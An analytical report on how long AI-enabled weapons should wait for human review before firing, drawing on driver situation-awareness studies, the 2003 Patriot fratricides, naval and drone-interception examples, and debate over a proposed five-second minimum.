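# Human-Review Delays in Autonomous Weapons When Rivals Allow Less Time

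## What a review delay is and why rivals' choices matter

A review delay is the time an AI-enabled weapon waits for a human to examine its recommendation before it fires. Several militaries field weapons whose software can find a target, track it and propose an attack within seconds, and some of these weapons can fire without anyone's approval. Whoever controls such a weapon must decide how long it waits. Waiting gives an operator the chance to stop an attack on the wrong target, but it also gives the enemy time to act, and an enemy whose own weapons wait less can use that time to fire first.

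### One engagement, from detection to firing

A warship is moving slowly near a busy port when a small boat turns toward it at high speed. Firing on the boat would be an engagement, which means the use of a weapon against a particular target. Firing comes at the end of a series of steps usually called the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain." In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021) gives both names and traces how US forces have automated more and more of these steps since the Second World War.

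*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a US naval weapons course hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the steps as detection, localization, classification, tracking, weapon selection and neutralization. On the warship, they run roughly as follows. The radar picks up a return that stands out from the clutter of waves and rain. Repeated measurements of range and bearing give the boat's position, then its course and speed. The system compares the boat's shape, radio emissions and behavior with those of attack craft and harmless traffic to estimate what it is. It then picks a weapon and recommends firing. An operator reviews the recommendation, and the gun either fires or does not.

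In the course's scenario, a watch officer on a cruiser does much of this by judgment. The officer follows an approaching aircraft for minutes and infers hostile intent only when the aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. An AI-enabled system assembles that picture itself, leaving the officer only the review near the end.

The table shows the times in an illustrative approach by the boat, which travels straight at the ship at 20 meters per second, or about 39 knots. All the numbers are invented except the gun's range. The U.S. Navy's *Mark 38* fact file lists a range of 2,700 yards, about 2,460 meters, for an older version of the 25-millimeter gun. Ships carry this gun against fast attack craft, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 38* (2021) page.

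| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 m | Radar detects the boat |
| 20 s | 3,600 m | The system has a steady track of its course and speed |
| 77 s | 2,460 m | The boat comes within the gun's range |
| 145 s | 1,100 m | The ship warns the boat to turn away |
| 155 s | 900 m | The boat has not turned; the system recommends firing |
| 185 s | 300 m | Last moment at which firing can still protect the ship |
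| 200 s | 0 m | The boat reaches the ship |

The decision window is the time between the recommendation and the last moment when firing is still useful. Here it runs from 155 to 185 seconds. If *d*₁ is the boat's distance at the recommendation, *d*₂ its distance at the last useful shot and *v* its speed, the window is (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / *v*, or (900 − 300) / 20 = 30 seconds. If the boat were moving at 30 meters per second, the window would be 20 seconds. If it instead came out from behind a freighter at 400 meters, the window would be at most five seconds, even if the system classified it instantly. A navy can lengthen the window in advance by buying sensors that recognize an attacker farther out, but the crew cannot lengthen it once the boat is on its way.

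The review delay is how long the system actually waits. If the operator studies the camera picture for eight seconds and then approves, the review delay is eight seconds and the gun fires with the boat 740 meters away.

A delay threshold is the minimum review delay that a state, a law or a commander requires. People choose it and can choose badly. A five-second threshold, the figure in one current US proposal, fits easily into a 30-second window but rules out firing in time if the window is three seconds. Such rules therefore tend to include exceptions. An exclusion exempts a whole class of systems, while a waiver lets a commander suspend the threshold for a mission. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would exclude systems that protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds,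 because their window is "a function of physics, not doctrine."

### When the boat is a fishing boat

An approaching boat may be an attacker or a crew heading home. On July 16, 2012, a security team on the USNS Rappahannock, a US Navy refueling ship, had to judge which one was approaching off the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. According to the official account, US Naval Forces Central Command's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), the crew warned the boat repeatedly, and the team fired on it with a .50-caliber machine gun when it kept coming. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Ship Fires on Boat off Dubai, Killing 1* (2012) reports that the spoken warning came at 1,200 yards, that at least one warning shot followed, and that the boat appeared to be heading for the port. The gunfire killed an Indian fisherman and wounded three others.

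A Navy investigation later found that the sailors had acted within their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may fire. Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013) reports that finding and attributes the Navy's caution to the 2000 suicide boat attack on the USS Cole, which killed 17 sailors. Any rule about waiting has to balance the risk of failing to stop an attack, as happened with the Cole, against the risk of firing on people who pose no threat, as happened with the Rappahannock.

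People made the decision on the Rappahannock without an AI recommendation, and it is unclear whether a few more seconds would have changed it. At the speed in the table, a boat would cover 1,200 yards in about 55 seconds. DW's *Shooting in Persian Gulf* (2012) reported that a day after the shooting, officials still could not say why the boat had approached. Extra review time helps when there is something to notice, such as fishing gear on deck or a radar track that belongs to another vessel, but it may not reveal a crew's intentions, however long the operator looks.

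In this report, a wrong engagement is one that a commander who knew the facts would have prevented. The nearest official term is "unintended engagement." *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, applies the term to force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

People make such errors too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Work attributes the mistake to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats and thinks better automation might have prevented it. That is a fair reason not to assume that every second of human involvement adds safety, but it bears more on how software presents information to an operator than on whether the operator should have time to read it.

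### What happens when the time runs out

Suppose the review time ends and the operator has not responded, perhaps because a second boat has appeared. What the gun does next depends on the human's role.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a human approves, so an attacking boat gets through if the operator doesn't respond. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a supervising human stops it, so if the operator doesn't respond and the boat is a fishing boat, its crew may die. With a human out of the loop, the system fires and no human can intervene in time.

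A delay threshold keeps a reflexive approval from taking effect at once when a human is in the loop, and guarantees a supervisor on the loop a minimum time to object. If the supervisor has less time than a person needs to see the alert and press a button, the human is out of the loop in practice.

The role is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the weapon. Work describes the Aegis system on US warships and the Army's Patriot air-defense system as human-on-the-loop weapons, with automatic modes for raids too large for operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a newer case, the Altius drones of the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether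 to engage. (In official US vocabulary, "semi-autonomous" roughly matches a human in the loop and "operator-supervised autonomous" a human on the loop.)

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that any of the three roles is good enough. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) ranks five levels of control. He rejects attack without human involvement, a "restricted time to veto," and approval of a machine-selected target, the last because of automation bias. He fully accepts only the level at which a human deliberates about the target before starting any attack.

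Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Sharkey argues that time pressure makes this bias worse because hurried people fall back on automatic judgments that suppress doubt and favor the computer's recommendation.

### Waiting longer and being surer

A delay threshold restricts how soon a weapon may act on a recommendation. It is easy to confuse with a confidence threshold, which is the certainty a system must report before it may recommend or carry out an engagement. A military can set either one without the other.

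ARI imagines an officer on a destroyer whose system reports 94 percent confidence that a fast attack craft is approaching her group. She has time to read the number but not to check whether the radio emitter behind it belongs to the vessel in the satellite image, or whether the software was trained on that type of hull seen from that angle. If the system has matched the emitter to the wrong ship, a stricter confidence threshold may not help, because the same mismatch can produce both the wrong answer and the high confidence. A person with time to compare the two sources might catch the mistake.

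A high confidence threshold can also use up the time that the delay threshold was supposed to reserve for human review. A system that must reach 99 percent confidence instead of 94 may have to watch the boat for longer before it recommends anything, while the boat keeps approaching. In the illustration, ten more seconds of watching would move the recommendation from 900 meters to 700 and cut the decision window from 30 seconds to 20.

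### Tempo and the opponent's clock

Military writers usually explain the value of speed with the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the early 1970s. A fighter observes what is happening, interprets it in light of the wider situation (orients), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Boyd claimed that a side that completes the cycle faster can keep its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Tempo is how fast a force completes these cycles relative to its opponent.

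Critics say Boyd's model is so general that it fits almost any decision. It does not show that a given number of seconds will matter in a given fight. Five seconds is a small part of the three minutes in the table but half of a ten-second exchange. The cycle also includes orientation, and a force that speeds through the cycle with a false picture of the situation only makes its mistakes sooner. A 2006 study by the US National Academies concluded that "faster is better" in naval engagements, but it listed both accuracy and latency, the lag between an event and the response, as critical attributes.

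### Why each side's delay matters to the other

The suicide boat has no review delay of its own that would affect the ship's decision. When both sides have weapons that recommend targets and fire, each side's review delay can limit how long the other has to decide in a fast exchange. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hostile warships classify each other as threats at the same moment, and each carries a weapon that would disable the other almost instantly. Ship A must wait five seconds before firing. If ship B must wait ten, A's operator gets a five-second review and A can still fire first. If B's government cuts its delay to two seconds, B fires before A's operator has finished the review, and A loses the ship even though its own rule has not changed.

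A long delay risks losing engagements to a faster opponent, and a short one risks wrong engagements. Each side's choice also changes the risks of the other side's choice. ARI, which favors a mandatory delay, concedes that it would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 goes further, stating that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes this passage alongside the document's warnings against relying on AI alone.

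Matching the rival's speed also raises the risk of an accidental exchange of fire, which the duel leaves out. Most encounters between hostile forces happen in peacetime or in a crisis, when neither government has decided to fight and the contact on the screen may be a patrol that has strayed. If A fires on it by mistake and B's systems return fire within two seconds, the two sides have exchanged fire before an officer on either ship can report the error. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or in haste. Once each side believes that the other's weapons will fire without delay, both have a reason to fire early, even if both would rather not fight.

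## What a few seconds of human review can achieve

A review delay is worth having only if operators use it to catch mistakes that would otherwise go through. Researchers could test this directly by showing trained weapons operators a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and varying how long they have to respond. Evidence of that kind is scarce. Resnick Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, describes the existing evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. ARI, which proposes a five-second minimum, relies instead on studies of drivers, calling them "a close civilian analog."

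### What drivers take in, and how fast

A self-driving car that reaches its limits hands control back to a person who may have been reading. That person has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Psychologists call the result "situation awareness", which consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how situation awareness grows with viewing time. Thirty-four participants watched animated clips of a three-lane highway from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around them. Each person saw 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When the screen went black, the participant rebuilt the final scene on an overhead map, placing each car and marking it as slower than their own, faster, or the same speed.

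Participants' car counts stopped improving noticeably at about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars at about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to people having to find the cars before they can watch how each one moves.

The table shows how much a longer look helped. Each figure is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

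| What participants judged | Gain from 3 to 7 seconds | Gain from 7 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Positions of the cars | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Relative speeds | 0.26 | 1.47 |

Only the 1.47 passes the strict test of statistical significance that Lu and colleagues applied.

ARI cites this experiment to claim that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, that their understanding grows until about seven seconds, and that more time then brings diminishing returns. The seven-second figure has some support from the car count and from a later paper by Lu, Happee and de Winter, which also gives about seven seconds as the time visually distracted drivers need to regain awareness.

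The three seconds has much less. Participants got better at putting cars in the right lane between one and three seconds and no better after that. In an earlier pilot, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. Three seconds was the minimum, and twelve was generally enough. Neither result marks a floor below which awareness is impossible. Nor did the main experiment find much growth between three and seven seconds, where ARI places it. (Clips of different lengths showed different traffic, so small differences between neighboring lengths mean little.)

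The claim about diminishing returns does not hold for judging speed, where most of the gain came after seven seconds. That could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a boat is attacking or heading for port. But radar measures speed directly, so with a good display a weapons operator may not have to estimate it, which was the slowest part of the driver's task.

Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general lead time because the time people need depends heavily on how complex the scene is. They also warn that their results may understate the time needed. Their participants came from an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average, and were alert and waiting for each clip to start. The task also tested perception more than understanding, since participants didn't have to decide which cars mattered or what to do about them.

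Harder tasks seem to take longer. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues compared drivers who had been in control throughout with drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the drivers who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been in control throughout.

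People's response times also vary widely. Claims Journal (2017) reports a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Nothing urgent was happening, so some of the slower drivers may not have been hurrying. But a minimum review time based on the average person would still be too short for many others.

An older experiment on radiologists, which Lu and colleagues also cite, is closer to an operator's task in one respect, because it asked people whether something was present in an image. Oestmann and colleagues (1988) found that radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 percent. The extra time helped more with subtle cancers, but the radiologists still missed about a quarter of them.

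### Old data and hurried trust

ARI's case also draws on combat research, but that research concerns delays in position updates rather than in human review. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defense research report, compared two aids for telling friends from enemies. An identify-friend-or-foe device sends a coded query and waits for the right reply. Blue-force tracking displays the last reported positions of friendly units. According to ARI, the report found that delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse.

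Those ten seconds are the age of the information on the screen. A friendly vehicle moving at 15 meters per second is 150 meters away from where a ten-second-old display shows it. An operator who studies a live picture for ten seconds still sees the vehicle's current position, and may end up with better information than at the start. The finding is a good reason to update displays quickly, but not to limit how long an operator thinks.

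Participants in Lu's driving experiment also had no computer telling them where the cars were, whereas a weapons operator starts from a machine's recommendation, which can lead to automation bias. Like Sharkey, ARI argues that time pressure makes the bias worse. It quotes a 2004 conference paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, which advises against high levels of automation in such settings because the decision aid cannot be perfectly reliable.

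Cummings also worked on the control interface for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile, where a test of a rough decision-aid prototype revealed the potential for automation bias. The result is a reason to worry about military operators in particular, but it does not by itself show how many extra seconds of review would weaken the bias.

Training may not remove automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Resnick Samotin describes the opposite error, "algorithm aversion," which is the premature distrust of automated outputs. An operator prone to it might use the extra seconds to find reasons to reject a correct recommendation.

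### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Army's Patriot system fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. The operator is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in separate incidents. Breaking Defense counted only 11 Patriot launches in the war, including those two.

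In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, traces the trouble to the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more cluttered airspace where the software is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but by his own account the warning had no effect.

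In the Tornado incident, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. As far as the crew could tell from the system, a missile was coming to destroy their unit, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense.

How long they had is uncertain. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact and cites Hawley, but Hawley gives no number of seconds. flyingpenguin's blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* says they had about sixty seconds to decide. A blog post is weak evidence, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely much on ARI's figure.

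The F-18 incident happened after the Army had tried to fix the problem. Commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Then electromagnetic interference caused a radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the units to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to become available fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it turned on its own seeker and found the F-18.

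The standby rule put a human step between the system's classification and the shot, as a delay threshold is meant to. The step failed because the person taking it misunderstood its effect. A few more seconds would have helped only if the tactical director had used them to ask which mode the batteries were in, or whether another sensor could see the missile.

An Army board of inquiry later concluded that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement even after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, which was to trust the system. If the board was right, there was time to stop the engagement and nobody used it, whereas Hawley's view implies that more time would have done little for a crew that had learned not to doubt the system.

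Hawley also doubts that people can watch an automated system for long periods and then intervene well. The Army general who asked for a review of the incidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator spends much of that minute working out what is happening. If that takes the first several seconds, a five-second review may achieve little.

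### How ARI arrived at five seconds

ARI combines the driving and combat research into a range. The lower end comes from the driving research, in which drivers needed at least three seconds to gain any awareness and the gains diminished after seven. The upper end comes from the ten-second delays in Bryant and Smith. ARI treats five seconds as a default minimum, subject to exclusions and waivers.

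One end measures how long a person takes to understand a scene, and the other measures how old the data can get before it becomes misleading. The driving studies could also support a figure other than five seconds, such as eight for someone worried mainly about hidden hazards, or twenty or more for someone worried about judging movement.

ARI could make a better case from other driving studies that Lu and colleagues review. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that after a warning, drivers took on average half a second to look up, a second and a half to put their hands on the wheel and about three seconds to check a mirror. Mok and colleagues (2015) found that few drivers given two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. These studies suggest that two seconds allows little more than a reflex and that the next few seconds can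 be very useful, though they do not establish that five seconds is enough for a decision to kill.

The Patriot example fits the proposal less well. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, which makes it odd to require only five seconds. In its essay, ARI accepts part of this objection, conceding that the Tornado case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the shoot-down, but says the minimum "can make a fix possible."

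ARI's ten seconds ran from detection to impact, while its proposed five would run from the recommendation to the shot. The crew that shot down the Tornado may therefore have had less than five seconds to decide. But in both incidents the system classified its target as an incoming missile, and ARI would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, so its rule might not have applied to either shoot-down.

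### Whether the final click helps

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company, question the value of a last-second approval. They picture an operator under fire after 18 hours awake, with seconds to confirm what the system has already concluded. The operator has no time for an independent check, so the approval may become "a ritual" even if it reassures the public.

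Human judgment could come earlier. A commander might authorize a system to attack enemy armored vehicles in a defined area for one hour, after setting its rules of engagement, confidence thresholds and procedures for aborting. The commander could think about those limits for hours instead of seconds, but would have to foresee what the system would meet. A commander setting limits in the morning cannot know that a bus will break down beside a tank in the afternoon.

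Wesley and Poynton also argue that machines may be better than people at recognizing targets. They cite a comparison by John Murray, the retired general who led US Army Futures Command. He said a young soldier who told friend from foe on 80 percent of vehicle flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 80 percent is a passing mark, not the soldiers' average score, and the 98.8 percent is a measured score on different material. The comparison does not show that the soldiers and the algorithms saw the same vehicles, or how either would do with smoke, damage or an enemy trying to hide.

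Human review can still be useful even if the two figures are taken at face value. Suppose they apply to boats near a port, that 10 boats in every 1,000 are attackers, and that the system and the operator are each as likely to misjudge an attacker as a harmless boat. At 98.8 percent accuracy, the system recommends firing on nearly all 10 attackers and about 12 of the 990 harmless boats. More than half of its recommendations to fire are wrong, because harmless boats are so much more common.

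If an operator who is right only 80 percent of the time reviews each recommendation, and the operator's errors are independent of the system's, the operator rejects nine or ten of the 12 wrong recommendations and about two of the ten right ones. Two or three harmless boats come under fire instead of 12, but about two attackers get through. The operator prevents most of the system's wrong engagements despite being much less accurate than the system.

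The benefit of human review depends on how independent the operator's judgment is from the software's. Review prevents no errors if the operator accepts every recommendation, and an operator who looks at the same misleading picture as the software will tend to make the same mistake, however carefully they look. Extra seconds are useful when the operator has another source to check, such as a camera image or a second radar, and enough time to check it.

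The illustration also assumes that the system stays as accurate in the field as in testing. ARI's main reply to claims that machines outperform humans is that it may not. A model trained on one landscape can fail on another while its confidence scores stay high. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analyzing imagery, was initially trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US tried to use it to monitor refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until it was trained on images of Ukraine.

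An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. ARI cites experiments in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign.

But ARI also says that neither the operator nor the system can flag some of these errors as they happen. If so, a few seconds of review will not catch them. The operator in the tape example can see the sign, but if an enemy has tampered with the training data and the screen shows only a label and a confidence score, the operator may see nothing wrong. How much review helps against deception therefore depends partly on whether the display shows the underlying evidence.

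In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that human judgment is needed most in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But he doubts that a machine can tell whether a child crouching by a city road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His distinction between air and ground combat is slightly too simple, since the Patriot shoot-downs happened in the air.

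His own experience also shows the limits of review. Twenty hours into a firefight in 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Every source had agreed, so a few more seconds with the same sources would probably have made him more confident. He thinks an AI system that could point out contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he would still leave the decision to a person.

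Wesley and Poynton are closer to this position than their main argument suggests. They acknowledge that machines can fail "opaquely and at scale," and note that the Patriot incidents killed three crew members. They want the strictest human review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets, and more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a limited area. They still disagree with ARI, mostly about whether a fixed number of seconds before firing should be the default.

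### What else review needs

ARI describes time as "a necessary but insufficient condition." It also calls for trained operators, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect their people to question the system. The Army made some changes of this kind after 2003. Crews now learn to query the Patriot to confirm or reject its classifications, and the Army added more oversight of engagement decisions. According to Hawley, operational tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as planned.

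A delay threshold gives a person time to look but doesn't ensure that they will. Under ARI's rule, an operator could press "approve" after one second, wait out the other four and still fully comply.

To learn how much a five-second delay helps, a military would have to put wrong recommendations into its exercises and count how many its crews catch at different delays. Asking operators whether they have enough time would not settle how long the delay should be, because the participants in Lu's experiment who felt short of time were not reliably the ones who did badly.

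## What the delay costs in combat

A review delay causes a weapon to miss the chance to engage a target when the decision window closes before the operator finishes the review. How often that happens depends on the weapons, the distances and the number of attackers.

### Three illustrations

In the first example, a ship's radar detects a single missile 23 km away, and the ship's gun can hit it only within the last 2 km. The table compares a missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, with one flying at 900. All the numbers are invented. Each time is the distance still to cover divided by the speed.

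| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 23 km | 77 s | 26 s |
| Share of that time taken by five seconds | 6.5% | 20% |
| Time to cover the last 2 km | 6.7 s | 2.2 s |
| Time left there after a five-second review | 1.7 s | None |

If the review starts when the missile is the full 23 km away, a five-second delay leaves enough time to defend against either missile. If it starts when the missile is only 2 km away, 1.7 seconds remain after the review for the gun to fire and its shells to reach the slower missile. The faster missile hits the ship before the review ends.

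But the operator can start the review before the missile comes within the gun's range. The slower missile takes 70 seconds to get from 23 km to 2 km, and the faster one takes 23 seconds. If the recommendation to fire comes early in that time, the operator can finish the review before the gun could have fired anyway, so the review doesn't delay the shot. Five seconds is too long when the missile first appears close to the ship, or when the system needs most of the approach to classify it.

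Suppose five missiles arrive together, the ship has 20 seconds to fire, and one operator spends five seconds on each recommendation. The operator has time to clear only four targets, so nobody reviews the fifth. With a human in the loop, the fifth missile gets through, whereas with a human on the loop, the system fires at it without review. A second operator would raise the limit to eight missiles, but the attacker could exceed that by sending nine.

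A delay threshold alone would not prevent this. With a supervisor on the loop, all five waits could run at once and end after five seconds. The ship would comply with a five-second rule and fire on five targets, though the supervisor had examined only one.

The third illustration returns to the duel between ships A and B, in which B won by firing three seconds sooner because its weapon hit almost instantly. Most weapons take longer to arrive. If both sides detect each other at the same moment, the slower side loses its shot only when

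*slower side's delay − faster side's delay > flight time of the faster side's weapon*

If ships A and B are 9 km apart and their missiles fly at 900 meters per second, a missile takes ten seconds to arrive. If A waits five seconds before firing and B fires immediately, A still fires five seconds before B's missile hits. Both ships may be lost, so firing first does not protect B. At 1.8 km, B's missile arrives in two seconds, hitting A before its wait is over, and A never fires.

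A could also lose its shot at the longer range if its missile needs guidance from the ship all the way to the target. But if A detects B ten seconds before B detects A, A can review for five seconds and still fire first.

### Missile and rocket defense

Some forces keep a human in the loop even in defense against rockets and missiles, where time is shortest. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre describes the US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, C-RAM, which protects bases from incoming rounds. C-RAM's radars identify and track each round, and its software marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. In theory, it could safely complete the engagement by itself. But an operator verifies that each target is a rocket or mortar round, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way,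 and presses a button to authorize the shot.

Scharre takes this description from one operator and gives no figure for how long the check lasts. The description does show that review is still possible in a fast setting when the operator has only two narrow questions to answer. Whether a boat's crew is hostile is a much harder question.

The arrangement fails when too many rounds arrive together. At least 30 countries have defenses, such as Aegis and Patriot, with automatic modes for these attacks. Scharre compares the operators' position to fast chess. A person working with a chess program can outplay the program alone, but with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. This suggests that a very short review can be worse than no review, though the comparison is loose, since a chess player looks for the best move and a weapons operator may only need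 to spot a bad one.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, accepts that people are too slow for some engagements, whether they are in the loop or on it. It proposes that a human "start the loop" instead, and notes that the US has used such weapons since 1979. One is Captor, a torpedo anchored to the seabed. A person makes the judgment when deciding to lay it, and it then launches itself once its sensors confirm a designated target within range.

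Firing without review can also harm the military that does it. Scharre considers a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft at each encounter. Patriot's encounters with friendly forces could number in the millions, so that rate would mean hundreds of friendly aircraft shot down in a major campaign. Friendly pilots may also start to defend themselves. The day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot's radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

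### Air combat

There is little public evidence on review delays in fights between aircraft, so the argument here rests mostly on the duel formula. Suppose two fighters are 45 km apart and their missiles average 900 meters per second. Each missile flies for 50 seconds, so a pilot who fires five seconds late can still fire before the first missile arrives. But that pilot may have to turn away to dodge it, and so lose a good shot without being hit. At a few hundred meters, where cannon shells arrive in about a second, a five-second delay is decisive.

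Large uncrewed aircraft may become fast opponents before cheap drones do. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Jake Steckler (2026) judges that capable autonomy is probably close for large uncrewed aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, which is meant to accompany crewed fighters. Small drones can't carry the sensors and computers that this autonomy needs.

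A strike over Kosovo suggests that a person could review a target while the weapon is in flight, without delaying the launch. On April 17, 1999, the crew of a US F-15E launched an AGM-130 at the reported position of a Serbian radar. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using an infrared picture from its nose. In the account Scharre quotes, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

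The officer had about nine seconds of useful review, all of it after launch. A crew that can divert a weapon in flight can launch it before deciding whether to strike, provided the link holds and there is somewhere harmless to send it. A rule that counts only the seconds before firing would leave out this review time. Launching early works better against a radar than in a duel, where the launch itself may make the other side fire back.

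### Drones over Ukraine

Russia sends large numbers of Shahed attack drones against Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine destroys many of them with small interceptor drones. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration of one interceptor, SkyFall's P1-SUN. The pilot flew it toward a Shahed decoy until its shape was clear on the screen, handed the steering to the software, and then pressed a button to order the strike.

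According to DroneXL, an interceptor pilot spends most of the engagement finding and tracking a small, fast target. Automating the chase therefore saves far more time than removing human review would. In a hypothetical ten-minute intercept, a five-second review would take less than 1 percent of the pilot's time. Software that flies the interceptor could free the pilot for the next target almost at once.

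Another interceptor automates more of the work. TechRadar's *First UAVs that can stalk and kill Russian Shahed drones autonomously* reports that the interceptor handles roughly 95 percent of the sequence from launch to destruction, while an operator still decides which drone to engage. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes that decision as a single click. The 95 percent figure comes from Ukrainian officials and doesn't measure how long the operator takes before clicking.

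Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a human approving each intercept, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security site. The piece argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire immediately under rules set in advance. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that an attacker can send more targets per minute than an operator can handle. But neither article measures how many targets an operator can handle, or how many drones get through because someone had to approve the shot.

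DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) reports that Russia is also testing faster, jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 km/h, too fast for any current interceptor to chase. Faster human review would not help current interceptors catch them.

If an interceptor is only slightly faster than its target, though, even a short wait lets the target get much farther before it is caught. In a hypothetical chase, the drone flies at 500 km/h and the interceptor at 550. During a five-second wait, the drone travels almost 700 meters. The interceptor needs another 50 seconds to make that up, so it catches the drone more than 7 km closer to the city. Launching from ahead of the drone would avoid most of this extra distance.

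Human-piloted interceptors have done well so far. According to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), interceptor missions succeed more than 60 percent of the time. DroneXL, citing The Economist, credits interceptors with 70 percent of the record 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed in January 2026. Both figures are wartime claims, and neither shows how many failures came from slow decisions, lost targets or bad flying. Still, they make it hard to argue that human involvement has crippled the defense.

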